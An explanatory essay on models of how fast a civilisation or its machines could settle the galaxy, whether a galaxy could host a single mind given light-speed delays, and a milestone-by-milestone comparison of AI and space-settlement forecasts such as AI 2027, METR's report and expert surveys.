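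Emigration is a poor way to relieve overcrowding. A planet of 8 billion people whose population grew by 1% a year would have to send away 80 million people every year to keep its population from growing. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues add that population pressure probably doesn't explain most human migrations on Earth. If settlers leave for other reasons, such as curiosity or fear of their neighbours, the growth rate at home is the wrong number to use in the equation.

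A probe also doesn't have to wander at random. It can aim at the nearest unsettled star, and it doesn't have to wait for its home to fill up. Wiley argues that for a civilisation of computers, exploration and settlement would be the same journey. The ship would carry the inhabitants as software, and work on the next ship would start on arrival. Even with random movement, Fisher's equation gives a fast wave for machines. If they double in number once a century and move ten light-years once a century, the wave travels at about 0.07 of light speed and reaches the far edge of the galaxy in 1.1 million years. The very long estimates follow from Newman and Sagan's assumptions about living settlers, not from diffusion itself.

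### Settlement that stalls

Settlement might also stop partway. Landis (1998), in *The Fermi Paradox*, modelled it using percolation theory, which covers questions such as whether water can seep through porous rock. He assumed that ships have a maximum range, and that colonies soon develop their own cultures because messages take years to arrive. In his model, each new colony either founds further colonies, with probability P, or never founds any.

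In Landis's model, the outcome depends on whether P, the probability that a colony goes on to found others, is above or below a critical value. Below it, expansion ends when colonies that have stopped expanding surround those that still want to. Above it, settlement can continue without limit but leaves some pockets empty. Near the critical value, both the settled and the empty regions can be enormous. Landis thought the galaxy could fill in a few million years if every colony kept expanding. Under his other assumptions, it never fills completely because some stars stay empty permanently.

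In his example, P is one third and each star has six neighbours on a cubic grid. The critical value for such a grid is about 0.31, so a small change in P could determine whether the galaxy fills up. Nobody has evidence for what P should be. A later percolation model by Galera, Galanti and Kinouchi (2018) also produces large voids and slow growth.

Landis's barriers hold only if the colonies in them last forever and never change type. Wiley simulated the same grid, with P still at one third, but let colonies die out after a time. A dead colony leaves a gap through which others can expand. In another version, each colony had a 1% chance of changing type at every step. In both versions settlement eventually resumed, and it went faster when Wiley combined them.

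A rough calculation shows why the barriers fail. Suppose 100 colonies with no interest in expanding surround the settled region, and each has a 1% chance of changing its mind in any thousand years. On average, one of them will do so every thousand years. For the barrier to last ten million years, each colony would have to be at least ten thousand times less likely to change its mind. Machines with fixed goals might be that consistent, but they might be just as consistent about expanding. Wiley also points out that self-replicating probes can carry on after the society that launched them has died.

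#### Moving stars

Stars in Landis's model stay fixed, but real stars drift relative to one another, at about 30 km a second near the Sun, or a ten-thousandth of the speed of light. A settlement with no suitable star in range can therefore wait for one to come closer. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues included this motion in simulations of 10,000 suitable stars at a time. They assumed that ships have a fixed speed and range, that only some stars are suitable, that every settlement keeps launching ships, and that each ship goes to the unsettled star it can reach soonest.

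Because stars move, settlement can spread across a galaxy even when ships are too slow or too short-ranged to advance it themselves. The fastest stars then carry settlements forward at about 100 km a second, so crossing a galaxy 100,000 light-years wide takes at most 300 million years. If the stars stood still, settlement would stall unless a cube with sides as long as the ships' range contained at least 0.88 suitable stars on average. At the density of stars near the Sun, ships would then need a range of about 7 light-years if every star were suitable, and about 34 if only one in a hundred were.

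Settlers also have to fill in the stars behind the wave. One settlement needs about 37 doublings to become a hundred billion, so this would take ten billion years only if settlements waited an average of 270 million years between launches. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues conclude that crossing and filling the galaxy takes about a billion years or less, even if the ships travel at only 30 km a second, a speed engineers can already achieve for planetary probes. They left out the galaxy's rotation, which stirs the stars further, and any improvement in the ships, both of which would shorten the time.

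But a galaxy that the wave has crossed need not stay full. If settlements last an average of T_s years and take T_l years to found a successor, the share of suitable systems with living settlements levels off at

1 − T_l/T_s

Settlements that last a million years and found a successor every 100,000 years would keep 90% of the systems occupied. If settlements died out faster than they founded new ones, the share would fall to zero, although small clusters of neighbouring systems could survive by resettling one another. In one simulation with a few such clusters, a typical system had an 89% chance of going a million years without settlers. These results weaken Hanson's argument that the absence of colonists points to a Great Filter, because an empty solar system might lie in a gap in a partly settled galaxy.

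Machines are less likely to leave these gaps. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues considered settlers who need a particular kind of planet, but a factory that needs only rock, metal and starlight could use most stars. If it could repair itself, it also wouldn't have to die out after a few hundred thousand years, though nobody has built a machine that has worked for even a thousand years.

### How fast the ships can go

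In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) asks how quickly a civilisation could settle the universe if speed were the goal. He assumes mature technology, including the ability to turn matter completely into energy, and finds that launch energy is rarely the main limit.

Braking is harder. To stop from 87% of light speed, a perfect rocket with pure light as its exhaust would need a starting mass 3.7 times its payload, while a fusion rocket would need about 64,000 times. At a tenth of light speed, the fusion rocket needs only 2.3 times, so travelers without a near-perfect engine have a strong reason to go slowly.

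Dust also limits how fast a probe can travel. At a tenth of light speed, a grain of 2.5 micrograms hits with as much energy as a quarter of a kilogram of TNT. Sandberg compares the energy of such impacts with the energy that holds a probe together, which for diamond is about 66 million joules per kilogram. The grain could break every bond in a one-kilogram diamond probe at 63% of light speed, and in a ten-kilogram probe at 97%. A real probe would fail well before all its bonds broke. If a tenth of that energy were fatal, the one-kilogram probe's limit would be 24% of light speed. Most interstellar grains are millions of times lighter than this one, and astronomers are unsure how common the heavy ones are.

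Heavier probes can carry shields, and a civilisation can send spares, but the number of probes it must launch for one to arrive grows exponentially with distance. If a probe met a fatal grain once every 10,000 light-years on average, a direct flight to the far edge of the galaxy would need about 2,200 probes for each target. Stopping every 10 light-years would take longer, but each hop would lose only one probe in a thousand.

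Interstellar gas is a lesser problem at these speeds. At 87% of light speed, hydrogen would deliver about 46 kilowatts per square metre to the front of the craft, about 34 times the intensity of sunlight at the Earth. Sandberg thinks a thick shield or a system to deflect the particles could in principle handle this, but the load rises steeply closer to light speed.

### Races to settle

Competition could bring the first launches forward. Sandberg considers two groups that start from the same place and each try to claim as much of the universe as they can, and assumes that nobody can take a claimed system by force. If each group can see what the other is doing, the one with more resources wins every target it wants, because it can match each of its rival's probes with a faster one. The weaker group's best hope is to launch early and in secret.

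The group that launches first doesn't always arrive first. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources travels to a target 200 light-years away at 0.83 of light speed, which takes 240 years. Its rival can reach only 0.55 of light speed and would take about 360 years. But if the rival first spreads to nearby stars and uses their resources for a faster launch, it can arrive after 214 years. To arrive first, it has to gather resources for at least 7 years to launch fast enough, but no more than 40 years or it falls too far behind.

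This example is optimistic because it assumes that matter is spread evenly through space and that a newly reached system can be converted into launch power instantly. Armstrong and Sandberg estimated that the conversion takes about 40 years, which alone would be enough to lose the race in this example. Over tens of thousands of light-years, however, a 40-year delay is trivial, so a civilisation in a hurry to reach the far edge should settle its neighbourhood first, even if it has no rivals.

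### Reasons not to go

A civilisation might also decide that self-replicating probes are too dangerous to build. Sagan and Newman argued in 1983 that any prudent civilisation would do so, because a copying error could produce a strain that consumed everything it reached, including its makers. Wiley replies that settling the galaxy takes about a hundred billion copies, while a human body goes through about 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, often without cancer. Engineers could also build in checks that stop any faulty copy from working.

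The comparison with cells offers limited reassurance because it assumes that a probe copies itself as reliably as a cell does, and because a runaway probe could spread to other stars, while a cancer ends when the patient dies. Precautions would slow settlement but need not prevent it. If each probe spent an extra century testing its copies, the 10-year stops in the table would become 110-year stops, and settlement at 0.1 of light speed would take 1.6 million years instead of 847,000.

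A related worry is that some probes might evolve into predators that live off the others. Wiley answers that predators would also have to stop and copy themselves, so they could not catch probes already moving outward at full speed. The predators might still cut off the regions beyond where they first appeared.

Vallstrom doubts that advanced societies or machines would want a whole galaxy. Human well-being rises roughly with the logarithm of income, so each further gain takes a larger increase in resources than the last. If the same holds for superintelligent machines, a second star would add little to their well-being and the billionth almost nothing. That may be true of comfort, but extra resources stay useful for longer when the goal is to compute as much as possible or keep rivals away. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues object more broadly that explanations of this kind require every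 settlement to lose interest permanently, because one that didn't could restart the wave of settlement.

### Waiting for faster ships

People who want to reach the stars as early as possible may still have a reason to stay at home. If ships keep improving, a later one could overtake the first. In 2006 Andrew Kennedy worked out when a traveller should leave. If a trip would take τ₀ years with today's ships and speeds double every h years, the total time to arrival after a wait of t years is

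t + τ₀ / 2^(t/h)

Leaving later means arriving earlier as long as each year's delay shortens the trip by more than a year. Kennedy assumed that speeds grow by 1.4% a year, which put the earliest arrival at Barnard's star, six light-years away, 712 years in the future.

Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, used a faster rate of growth in speed. Top speeds doubled about every 15 years between 1804, when a steam locomotive moved at about a metre a second, and 2015, when the Voyager 1 spacecraft was travelling at 17 km a second. At that rate, someone planning a trip that would take 100 years today would arrive earliest by waiting 33 years. The trip would then take 22 years, for a total of 55. Once a trip takes less than about 22 years, waiting no longer brings an earlier arrival. With this rate and Voyager's speed as the starting point,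 Kennedy's formula gives an earliest arrival at Barnard's star only about 205 years away.

The gap between 712 and 205 years shows how much the result depends on the growth rate, and Heller doesn't claim that the trend will continue. The record speed for a craft leaving the solar system hasn't risen since 1980, when Voyager 1 reached its present speed. The argument also assumes that starships will improve while people wait, which may not happen if everyone puts off building them.

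Heller also adjusted the formula to account for the speed of light, which limits how much faster later ships can be. For Alpha Centauri, 4.3 light-years away, waiting stops being worthwhile once ships reach about 20% of light speed. For a star 16.6 light-years away the figure is 57%, and for very distant targets it approaches light speed. Travellers to the far side of the galaxy should therefore wait the longest, but at Heller's rate, ships would improve from 20% to 90% of light speed in only about 45 years. That wait would shorten a direct flight to the far edge by about 300,000 years.

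If dust or radiation limited how fast ships could travel, a civilisation would have no reason to delay launching once its ships reached that limit. It could also leave early and still benefit from later advances. It could send slow probes to nearby stars at once, then radio plans for better engines to the colonies, which could use them for the next launch.

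## Whether a galaxy could hold a single mind

Colonies that exchange engine designs by radio are still separate minds. To become a single mind, they would have to make decisions together, and each of those decisions would have to wait for signals to cross the galaxy.

### The size limit from light lag

Suppose a mind has to combine information from all its parts within a time t. No signal travels faster than light, so the mind's width D can be at most

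D = c × t

where c is the speed of light. If the parts also need a reply, the limit is half of that. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, applied this limit to a human-like mind running as software at normal speed. He put its maximum width at 30,000 km, the distance light travels in a tenth of a second and a little over twice the Earth's diameter. A wider mind could exist, but it would have to think more slowly than people do.

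The table shows how many exchanges fit into ten billion years, roughly the galaxy's age. An exchange is a signal sent across the mind and the reply to it. The last column shows how long a person would take to have the same number of exchanges at ten per second.

| Width of the mind | Signal across and back | Exchanges in ten billion years | Same number in a human mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Earth | 0.085 seconds | 4 billion billion | 12 billion years |
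| The Earth's orbit | 33 minutes | 160 trillion | 500,000 years |
| Neptune's orbit | 17 hours | 5 trillion | 17,000 years |
| The Sun to the nearest star | 8.5 years | 1.2 billion | 3.7 years |
| 1,000 light-years | 2,000 years | 5 million | 6 days |
| The Milky Way | 200,000 years | 50,000 | 83 minutes |

The astronomer Gregory Laughlin made a similar count in Nautilus' *Can a Living Creature Be as Big as a Galaxy?*. He estimated that about 2 trillion signals can cross the brain one after another in a human lifetime, while only "10,000 or so" could have crossed the galaxy since it formed. Ten billion years would actually allow about 100,000 one-way crossings, but even with that higher figure, a galaxy-wide mind would need 20 million times the galaxy's present age to fit in 2 trillion.

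These figures measure how often the parts can consult one another, not how much they think. The part of the mind at each star could work on a problem for 100,000 years and then send out a large body of results. The galaxy could therefore do an immense amount of thinking, but it could complete at most 50,000 successive rounds of discussion in ten billion years.

### Faster minds have to be smaller

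If a mind runs a million times faster than a human one, a tenth of a second of its thinking takes 100 billionths of a second, and light travels only 30 metres in that time. *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* points out that such a mind could hold a conversation only with others in the same building. For a mind a billion times faster than a human one, the distance shrinks to 3 cm. To a mind running at a million times human speed, a message across the galaxy would seem to take 100 billion years.

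Sandberg measured this problem with a ratio:

delay ratio = width / (signal speed × time per step)

A step is one basic operation, such as the firing of a neuron. The human brain is about 10 cm wide, its signals travel at about 100 metres a second and its neurons take about a thousandth of a second per step, so its ratio of signal crossing time to step time is about 1. Sandberg also sketched an imaginary computer called Zeus, a nearly solid ball of diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 km. Its components would switch in about a trillionth of a second, giving a ratio of about 40 billion. A galaxy-wide computer with the same components would have a ratio of about 3×10²⁴. Its ratio would fall to 1 only if each component took 100,000 years per step.

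Animals with larger brains have partly avoided this problem by speeding up their signals, which a mind that already sends its signals at the speed of light can't do. *Spacetime Bounds on Consciousness (2026)*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, uses published measurements of the nerve fibres that join the two halves of primate brains. The heaviest brain in the sample weighs 148 times as much as the lightest, so it should be about five times as wide, but signals take only about 3.4 times as long to cross between its halves.

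One advantage of slower thinking is that it produces less heat. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* calculates that a computer that gave off as much heat per cubic metre as a human brain, and cooled only through its surface, could have a radius of only about 2 km before it melted. For one type of very small component, the limit is 470 metres at full speed. Running the components at about 3% of full speed would cut the heat a thousandfold and raise the limit to 470 km. The larger computer could do more computing in total, but it would be less unified, because the regions that can stay synchronised would be only about 32 times as wide and there would be some 30,000 times as many of them.

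### Gathering a galaxy into a dense core

A civilisation that wants to think as one mind therefore has a reason to move its computers closer together. In an August 1997 mailing-list discussion, a contributor writing as Hara Ra suggested making the galaxy denser, since most of it is empty space. The civilisation could put its processors in a compact core and keep most of its fuel far outside, sending in energy as the core needed it.

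Gravity limits how dense the core can be. The Milky Way's stars have a combined mass of roughly 60 billion Suns, which would collapse into a black hole if packed into a ball less than about two light-weeks across. A signal would take about four weeks to cross a core of that size and return, which would allow some 130 billion exchanges in ten billion years instead of 50,000. By the measure in the table, that equals about 420 years of human thought. A core that contained only the processors could be much smaller and faster.

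Ćirković and Bradbury, in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, also expect advanced civilisations to stay compact, more like city-states than empires. They doubt that a civilisation would gain anything by scattering its parts across the galaxy. They suggest that once an intelligence is complex enough, it becomes very hard to move one part so far away that signal delays matter. The historical comparison is weak evidence, as they partly admit, but the point about delay doesn't depend on it.

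They would put these civilisations in the cold outer parts of the galaxy, because the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information falls with temperature. Density would also matter less to a civilisation that ran its computers extremely slowly to make its fuel last, because it would lose less by waiting for signals. The case for a dense core is strongest if the civilisation wants to think quickly.

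Such a core could be a single mind with a galaxy's resources, but its parts would not span the galaxy. To build a mind that spans the galaxy with only short delays between its parts, a civilisation would need something like wormholes, shortcuts through space that might link those parts. Sandberg discusses wormholes, but nobody knows whether they can exist.

### Slow minds made of fast parts

A large mind might also accept the delays and leave urgent work to its parts. Sandberg points out that the human brain already does something like this. Its simpler systems handle much of perception and movement quickly, and slower ones step in when needed. He conjectured that a mind with many more levels could be much larger and still act as a unit. Sandberg (1997) had suggested this for a galaxy in reply to Hara Ra. Quick minds around different stars would see one another as individuals, while slower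 minds at higher levels would gradually merge. The universe might then seem to move at a convenient speed to the whole mind, even if it seemed almost frozen to its members.

Leaving urgent decisions to lower levels would let a galaxy-wide mind survive emergencies that it was too slow to notice, but the highest level would have little control. If each star system made one important decision a year, it would make 200,000 of them before a message could cross the galaxy and a reply could return. In that time, stars drifting apart at 30 km a second would move 20 light-years farther from each other. The highest level could usefully decide only matters that change very slowly, such as how to divide the galaxy's remaining fuel.

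### Brains, ant colonies and scientists

Whether such an arrangement counts as one mind depends on how closely its parts have to work together. *Spacetime Bounds on Consciousness* proposes a strict test for a single conscious mind. All the ingredients of an experience must be present at the same instant, and the parts that hold them must be able to exchange signals within a short window, θ. If signals travel at speed v, this gives

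D ≤ κvθ

where κ is 1 if every part communicates through a central hub, and ½ if every part has to exchange signals directly with every other. With a window of 20 thousandths of a second and signals at 10 metres a second, a mind with a hub could be 20 cm wide. A brain can pass this test, but by the preprint's reckoning an ant colony or a human population can't.

For the Milky Way, the window would have to be at least 100,000 years, even with a hub. The ingredients of each experience would also have to last that long, or some would vanish before the others arrived. A machine could perhaps store a thought unchanged for 100,000 years, but the quick minds in Sandberg's arrangement would keep revising their thoughts, so they would have to save fixed versions for the slow level. The preprint also describes a looser test, in which the ingredients only have to occur within the same window, not at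 the same instant. It warns that this test would find consciousness almost everywhere.

Both tests are about consciousness, but a group can make decisions without being conscious as a group. An ant colony can choose a new nest even though few of its ants have seen more than one candidate site. The colony behaves as one mind in the sense that it combines information from many ants into a choice they all carry out. A galaxy could do the same for decisions that can wait hundreds of thousands of years.

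A scientific community meets a weaker standard. Its published results serve as a shared memory, but its members disagree and pursue their own aims. Delay does less harm to such a community, because a theorem is still true after a journey of 100,000 years. A settled galaxy could easily count as one mind in this sense, but so could humanity today. Integration as defined at the start also requires joint decisions, so the ant colony is a more useful comparison.

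### Why separated settlements diverge

Members of a colony or a scientific community meet or exchange messages often enough to influence one another. Populations that lose contact tend to diverge because different mutations arise in each, different variants spread by chance, and local conditions differ. They can diverge even under identical conditions. After 31,500 generations, only one of Lenski's twelve bacterial populations had evolved the ability to use citrate.

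A little migration can prevent much of the divergence due to chance. For genes that don't affect survival, a standard approximation in population genetics is

F = 1 / (1 + 4Nm)

Here N is the size of each population, m is the share of each population that arrives from elsewhere each generation, and F is the share of all genetic variation due to differences between populations. F is 0.2 with one migrant per generation. With one every hundred generations, it is 0.96, and the populations have almost nothing in common at those genes.

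*Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* applies a similar idea to cultures. When messages took months to cross a continent, people changed their customs and speech faster than news of the changes could spread, and dialects became separate languages. The Indo-European languages grew apart within five or six thousand years. A message would take nearly twenty times as long to cross the Milky Way. According to the essay, very fast minds would grow apart even on Earth, because messages between continents would seem so slow to them.

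Distant settlements could still stay in contact despite the long delay. Once the first signals had crossed the galaxy, more could arrive every day, each 100,000 years old. Neighbouring stars could exchange news within a decade or so. The galaxy's cultures might then resemble a chain of villages in which people understand the dialect next door but not the one at the far end. How much the cultures at opposite ends differed would depend on how quickly each settlement changed and whether it still took old news seriously.

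### Whether exact copies would diverge

Machines could try to prevent divergence by carrying exact copies of the same aims. Suppose the aims take up a billion bits, every one of a hundred billion stars receives them, and each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. With one copy per star, the galaxy would contain about 100 trillion wrong bits. If each star kept five copies and settled every bit by majority vote, only about 1,000 would be wrong. With seven copies, there would probably be none. These figures assume that errors strike each copy independently, and voting would not protect against a design fault or tampering that affects all the copies.

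Accidental copying errors are therefore a much smaller problem for machines than mutations are for living things. Learning is harder to control, because a probe has to learn about its new star to build anything there. Copies with the same aims but different experiences may reach different decisions, and may also disagree about what the aims mean. For example, two copies ordered to protect intelligent life could disagree about whether a new kind of machine counts.

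Copies of a mind can have identical aims and still not cooperate. If each copy wants as much energy as possible for itself, they are rivals. If they all want the same outcome for the galaxy, they can cooperate with very few messages. Each can follow a plan made before departure and predict fairly well what the others will do, because they think alike. A galaxy could thus have one set of aims without being one mind, and this would be much easier to achieve than integrating the copies into one mind.

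Giving every colony the same original aims would also preserve any mistake in them. A correction could take up to 100,000 years to arrive, and the colonies would need a way to tell that it was genuine. A rival could send false aims by radio if the colonies accepted changes that way, but refusing all changes would make the mistake permanent.

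## Forecasts compared, milestone by milestone

Forecasters have put dates on most of the milestones between today's AI and a settled galaxy. The dates for advanced AI run from 2027 to 2116, and estimates for filling the galaxy run from three centuries to more than a billion years. Much of the spread exists because forecasters define the milestones differently or attach different conditions to their dates.

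### *AI 2027* and its revisions

The best-known fast forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), describes in detail how a leading company might automate its own research. In its scenario, AI has made research ten times faster by the middle of 2027, and superintelligence follows by the end of the year.

*AI 2027* places the event in 2027, which its authors thought was the most likely single year, but their medians, the dates by which they gave it a 50% chance, were later. For example, someone who gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 15%, 2029 12% and 2030 10% thinks 2027 is the most likely year but doesn't reach 50% until 2030. Scott Alexander, a co-author, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat it as an "80th percentile fast scenario". The forecast of coding ability behind the story, Lifland and Jurkovic's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), also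 assumed no catastrophe, no deliberate slowdown and no serious supply-chain disruption.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, directs the AI Futures Project, which has revised its dates several times. Its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives his median forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly human-level AI, as 2027 as of January 2025, 2028 as of February and the end of 2029 as of August. That December the group improved its model of how AI speeds up research, and its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put fully automated coding three to five years later than the original model had.

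In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo then moved his median for an "automated coder" earlier again, from late 2029 to mid-2028. AI reaches this level when a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that actual progress had run at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. The scenario was about right on how far Chinese models lagged behind American ones. But it overestimated how prominent AI would be in public opinion, and it wrongly had the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026.

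The same update describes a simple way to date the automated coder. It tracks how much faster AI makes programmers, and assumes that the gain doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers worked twice as fast with AI as without it, that the gain doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The wait is then

5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

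which ends around May 2028. Kokotajlo treats a present speed-up of only 1.04 times as roughly the lowest plausible value. That would make the present gain 25 times smaller, but the date would slip by only about two years, to spring 2030. A doubling time of ten months instead of five would delay it almost as much. The forecast therefore depends far more on the gain continuing to double quickly than on how useful AI is to programmers now.

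### The revision of November 2026

Three months later the group changed its view sharply, mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Even in the fastest version of the group's August model, the chance of such a speed-up by November was less than 4%.

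They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. A company would prefer such AI working alone to the best human research team in the world working without AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. On his blog TheZvi, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Eli Lifland as saying his median for the superhuman researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. Mowshowitz puts the chance of one in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

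In the group's August grading, events had moved more slowly than its scenario, but by November they had apparently overtaken it. Lifland and colleagues could not determine why their model had failed. Their new dates come from several extrapolations, which give results between February 2027 and mid-2028. The agreement among these results is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods use measurements from the same company.

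Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the key evidence as commercially sensitive. OpenAI published richer data the same month and, on a similar measure, found only a small increase in its rate of progress. Anthropic may use AI more effectively in research, or the measure may be too noisy to distinguish a small acceleration from a large one.

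At the low end of METR's range, progress would be 1.3 times as fast as before. If AI supplied 80% of that gain, AI alone would speed progress up by a factor of about 1.24. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to TheZvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The low end would therefore fit earlier expectations, but those expectations need a large revision if the central estimate is right.

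Most of these dates are for AI that can take over research, which may not yet be superintelligent. Before the November update, Kokotajlo put the chance of superintelligence by 2029 at about 50%, according to Sözcü's *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*. Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, told readers in November that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year", Mother Jones reports. "Naively" is an important qualification because computing power was also growing fast.

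### Surveys and forecasting sites

Broader groups give later dates. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked its panel of AI experts about AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming that happens, the median year was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records on other questions. An expert with both median views would therefore give the milestone about a 40% chance by 2050. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

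The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports a 50% chance by 2047 that unaided machines would outperform people at every task, assuming that science continues without serious disruption. The 50% date for machines able to do every human occupation was 2116. The two dates are 69 years apart, although they ought to be similar because occupations are made up of tasks. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than the date from a survey held only a year before.

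Metaculus is a site that combines its users' forecasts. On 26 July 2026, its list of AGI questions showed August 2028 for the first "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first "general AI system". To qualify as the second, a single system must pass several tests, including a long conversation with judges and the assembly of a model car, so a system that transformed research but could not control a robot would not count. Neither question has been settled, so nobody can grade these forecasts yet.

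### Forecasts for space

Few people give dates for milestones beyond superintelligence. In *AI 2027*'s more hopeful ending, people start to colonise space at the very end of the 2020s or in the early 2030s. In Edge's *The Intelligent Universe* in 2002, the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected intelligence to use nearly all the matter and energy in and around the solar system within 200 years. If light speed turned out not to be a limit, he thought intelligence could saturate the whole universe within 300 years.

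Kurzweil assumed that computing capacity multiplies by a thousand every decade, or doubles about once a year. In 300 years, it would grow by a factor of 10⁹⁰, which is close to one estimate of the number of bits the universe can hold. The calculation leaves out distance. At light speed, ships could travel at most 300 light-years in that time, so Kurzweil needed shortcuts such as wormholes, which he stressed were a conjecture. Without them, he said, intelligence would spread slowly beyond the solar system.

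Kurzweil's solar-system figure is based on growth in computation, which can continue after the power supply stops growing if computers become more energy-efficient. Two hundred yearly doublings would multiply computation by about 10⁶⁰. His figure is therefore not necessarily pessimistic, even though human power use would match the Sun's whole output after only 44 yearly doublings.

In TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber predicts human-level AI within a few decades and superhuman AI very soon afterwards. He accepts the speed of light as a limit, and expects AI to begin spreading through the galaxy this century and to cover it within a few hundred thousand years, partly by travelling as radio signals. Radio would let an AI move quickly between settled stars, but probes have to build the receivers first, so settlement can't spread faster than the probes travel.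 If probes travelled at 0.3 of light speed and stopped for ten years every ten light-years, settlement would take about 330,000 years, which is consistent with his forecast.

His date for superintelligence is less convincing. *AI and the (Really) Big Picture* (2023) describes a pattern he found in history that converges in about 2040, at a point he calls Omega. He repeatedly divides the 13.8 billion years since the Big Bang by four and counts each result back from Omega. The first two results are 3.5 billion years, for the origin of life, and 900 million, for animal-like life. The fifteenth is 13 years, which puts cheap AI with the power of a human brain in about 2030.

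A series like this converges no matter which events are matched to it, and some important event is easy to find near each date. The origin of complex cells doesn't fit the series. Their oldest widely accepted fossils are about 1.7 billion years old. On a scale where each step divides the age by four, that is almost exactly midway between the second and third dates. None of Schmidhuber's dates for AI has arrived yet.

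In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, Holden Karnofsky divides the distance to the galaxy's outer edge by the speed of a fast existing spacecraft and gets about 1.4 billion years. He considers this a massive overestimate of how long settlement would take.

### The dates side by side

| What has to happen | Forecaster | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Kokotajlo, in April's update from the AI Futures Project | Mid-2028 (median) | Not clearly stated at the time |
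| AI alone beats the best human research team without AI | Lifland and colleagues | Probably 2027 | No deliberate slowdown |
| AI outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks | Lifland and colleagues | 35–65% chance before 2028 | No deliberate slowdown |
| One AI system passes a set of tests, including building a model car | Metaculus | October 2032 | Public announcement |
| AI outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Forecasting Research Institute | 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters | Most of the panel agrees before 2100 that it exists |
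| Machines outperform people at every task | Grace and colleagues | 50% chance by 2047 | Science continues undisrupted |
| Machines can do every human occupation | Grace and colleagues | 50% chance by 2116 | Science continues undisrupted |
| Superintelligence | Kokotajlo, in Sözcü | About 50% chance by 2029 | None reported |
| People start to colonise space | *AI 2027*, in Astral Codex Ten | About 2030 | The scenario's hopeful ending |
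| Intelligence uses nearly all the solar system's matter and energy | Kurzweil, in Edge | By about 2200 | Computing keeps growing exponentially |
| AI covers the galaxy | Schmidhuber, in TelecomTV | A few hundred thousand years from now | Departure this century |
| Intelligence fills the reachable universe | Schmidhuber, in *AI and the (Really) Big Picture* | Tens of billions of years from now | Light speed is a limit |
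| Intelligence saturates the universe | Kurzweil, in Edge | By about 2300 | Light speed is not a limit |

Several of the largest gaps between forecasts disappear once the milestones are clear. The 2027 date for a superhuman researcher doesn't contradict the 2116 date for every occupation, because AI could take over AI research long before robots could do every physical job. Kurzweil and Schmidhuber differ by billions of years on filling the universe, but they would largely agree if Kurzweil gave up his shortcuts around the speed of light. Space colonisation starting around 2030 could mean a small base and a few factories, with most of the 44 doublings still to come.

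Two people who agree about the technology can still predict different dates if they expect different government policies. Since August, the AI Futures Project has given dates for progress at the fastest technically feasible pace, without government intervention. The group also proposes international rules that would delay superintelligence from about 2030 to 2040, according to Sözcü. Someone who accepted its technical forecast but expected governments to adopt those rules would predict a date about ten years later.

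#### The disagreements that remain

Lifland and colleagues genuinely disagree with the Forecasting Research Institute's experts. Lifland and colleagues think AI better than the top experts could easily come before 2028. The institute's median is 2050 for a lower level of ability, AI better than nine professionals in ten. Part of the difference may be that the institute's milestone requires every occupation, so a single one that is hard to automate is enough to delay it. The institute's survey also came before METR's report. Neither point seems large enough to explain a gap of more than twenty years.

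Forecasters disagree mainly about whether AI's contribution to research will keep accelerating and how much weight a short recent trend deserves. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that such disputes depend more on people's views of history than on the technology. They give the example of the historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction in the 1900s and concluded that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Kurzweil, by contrast, argues from past technologies that each one levels off but its successor improves faster, so progress as a whole never plateaus.

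Kurzweil accepts that individual technologies plateau but still forecasts fast progress. He gives no reason why a successor technology must arrive promptly, and a long delay to superintelligence would depend on one arriving late. Fisher and Severini's explanation is too broad to account for the dispute over METR's report. More data from Anthropic and OpenAI could show whether research has doubled in speed, even if people still disagree about the history of coal.

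The main open questions for the later milestones are how fast industry can double and how long probes must stop at each star. These two factors affect when the galaxy fills up much more than the date of superintelligence does, but forecasters have given them far less attention.

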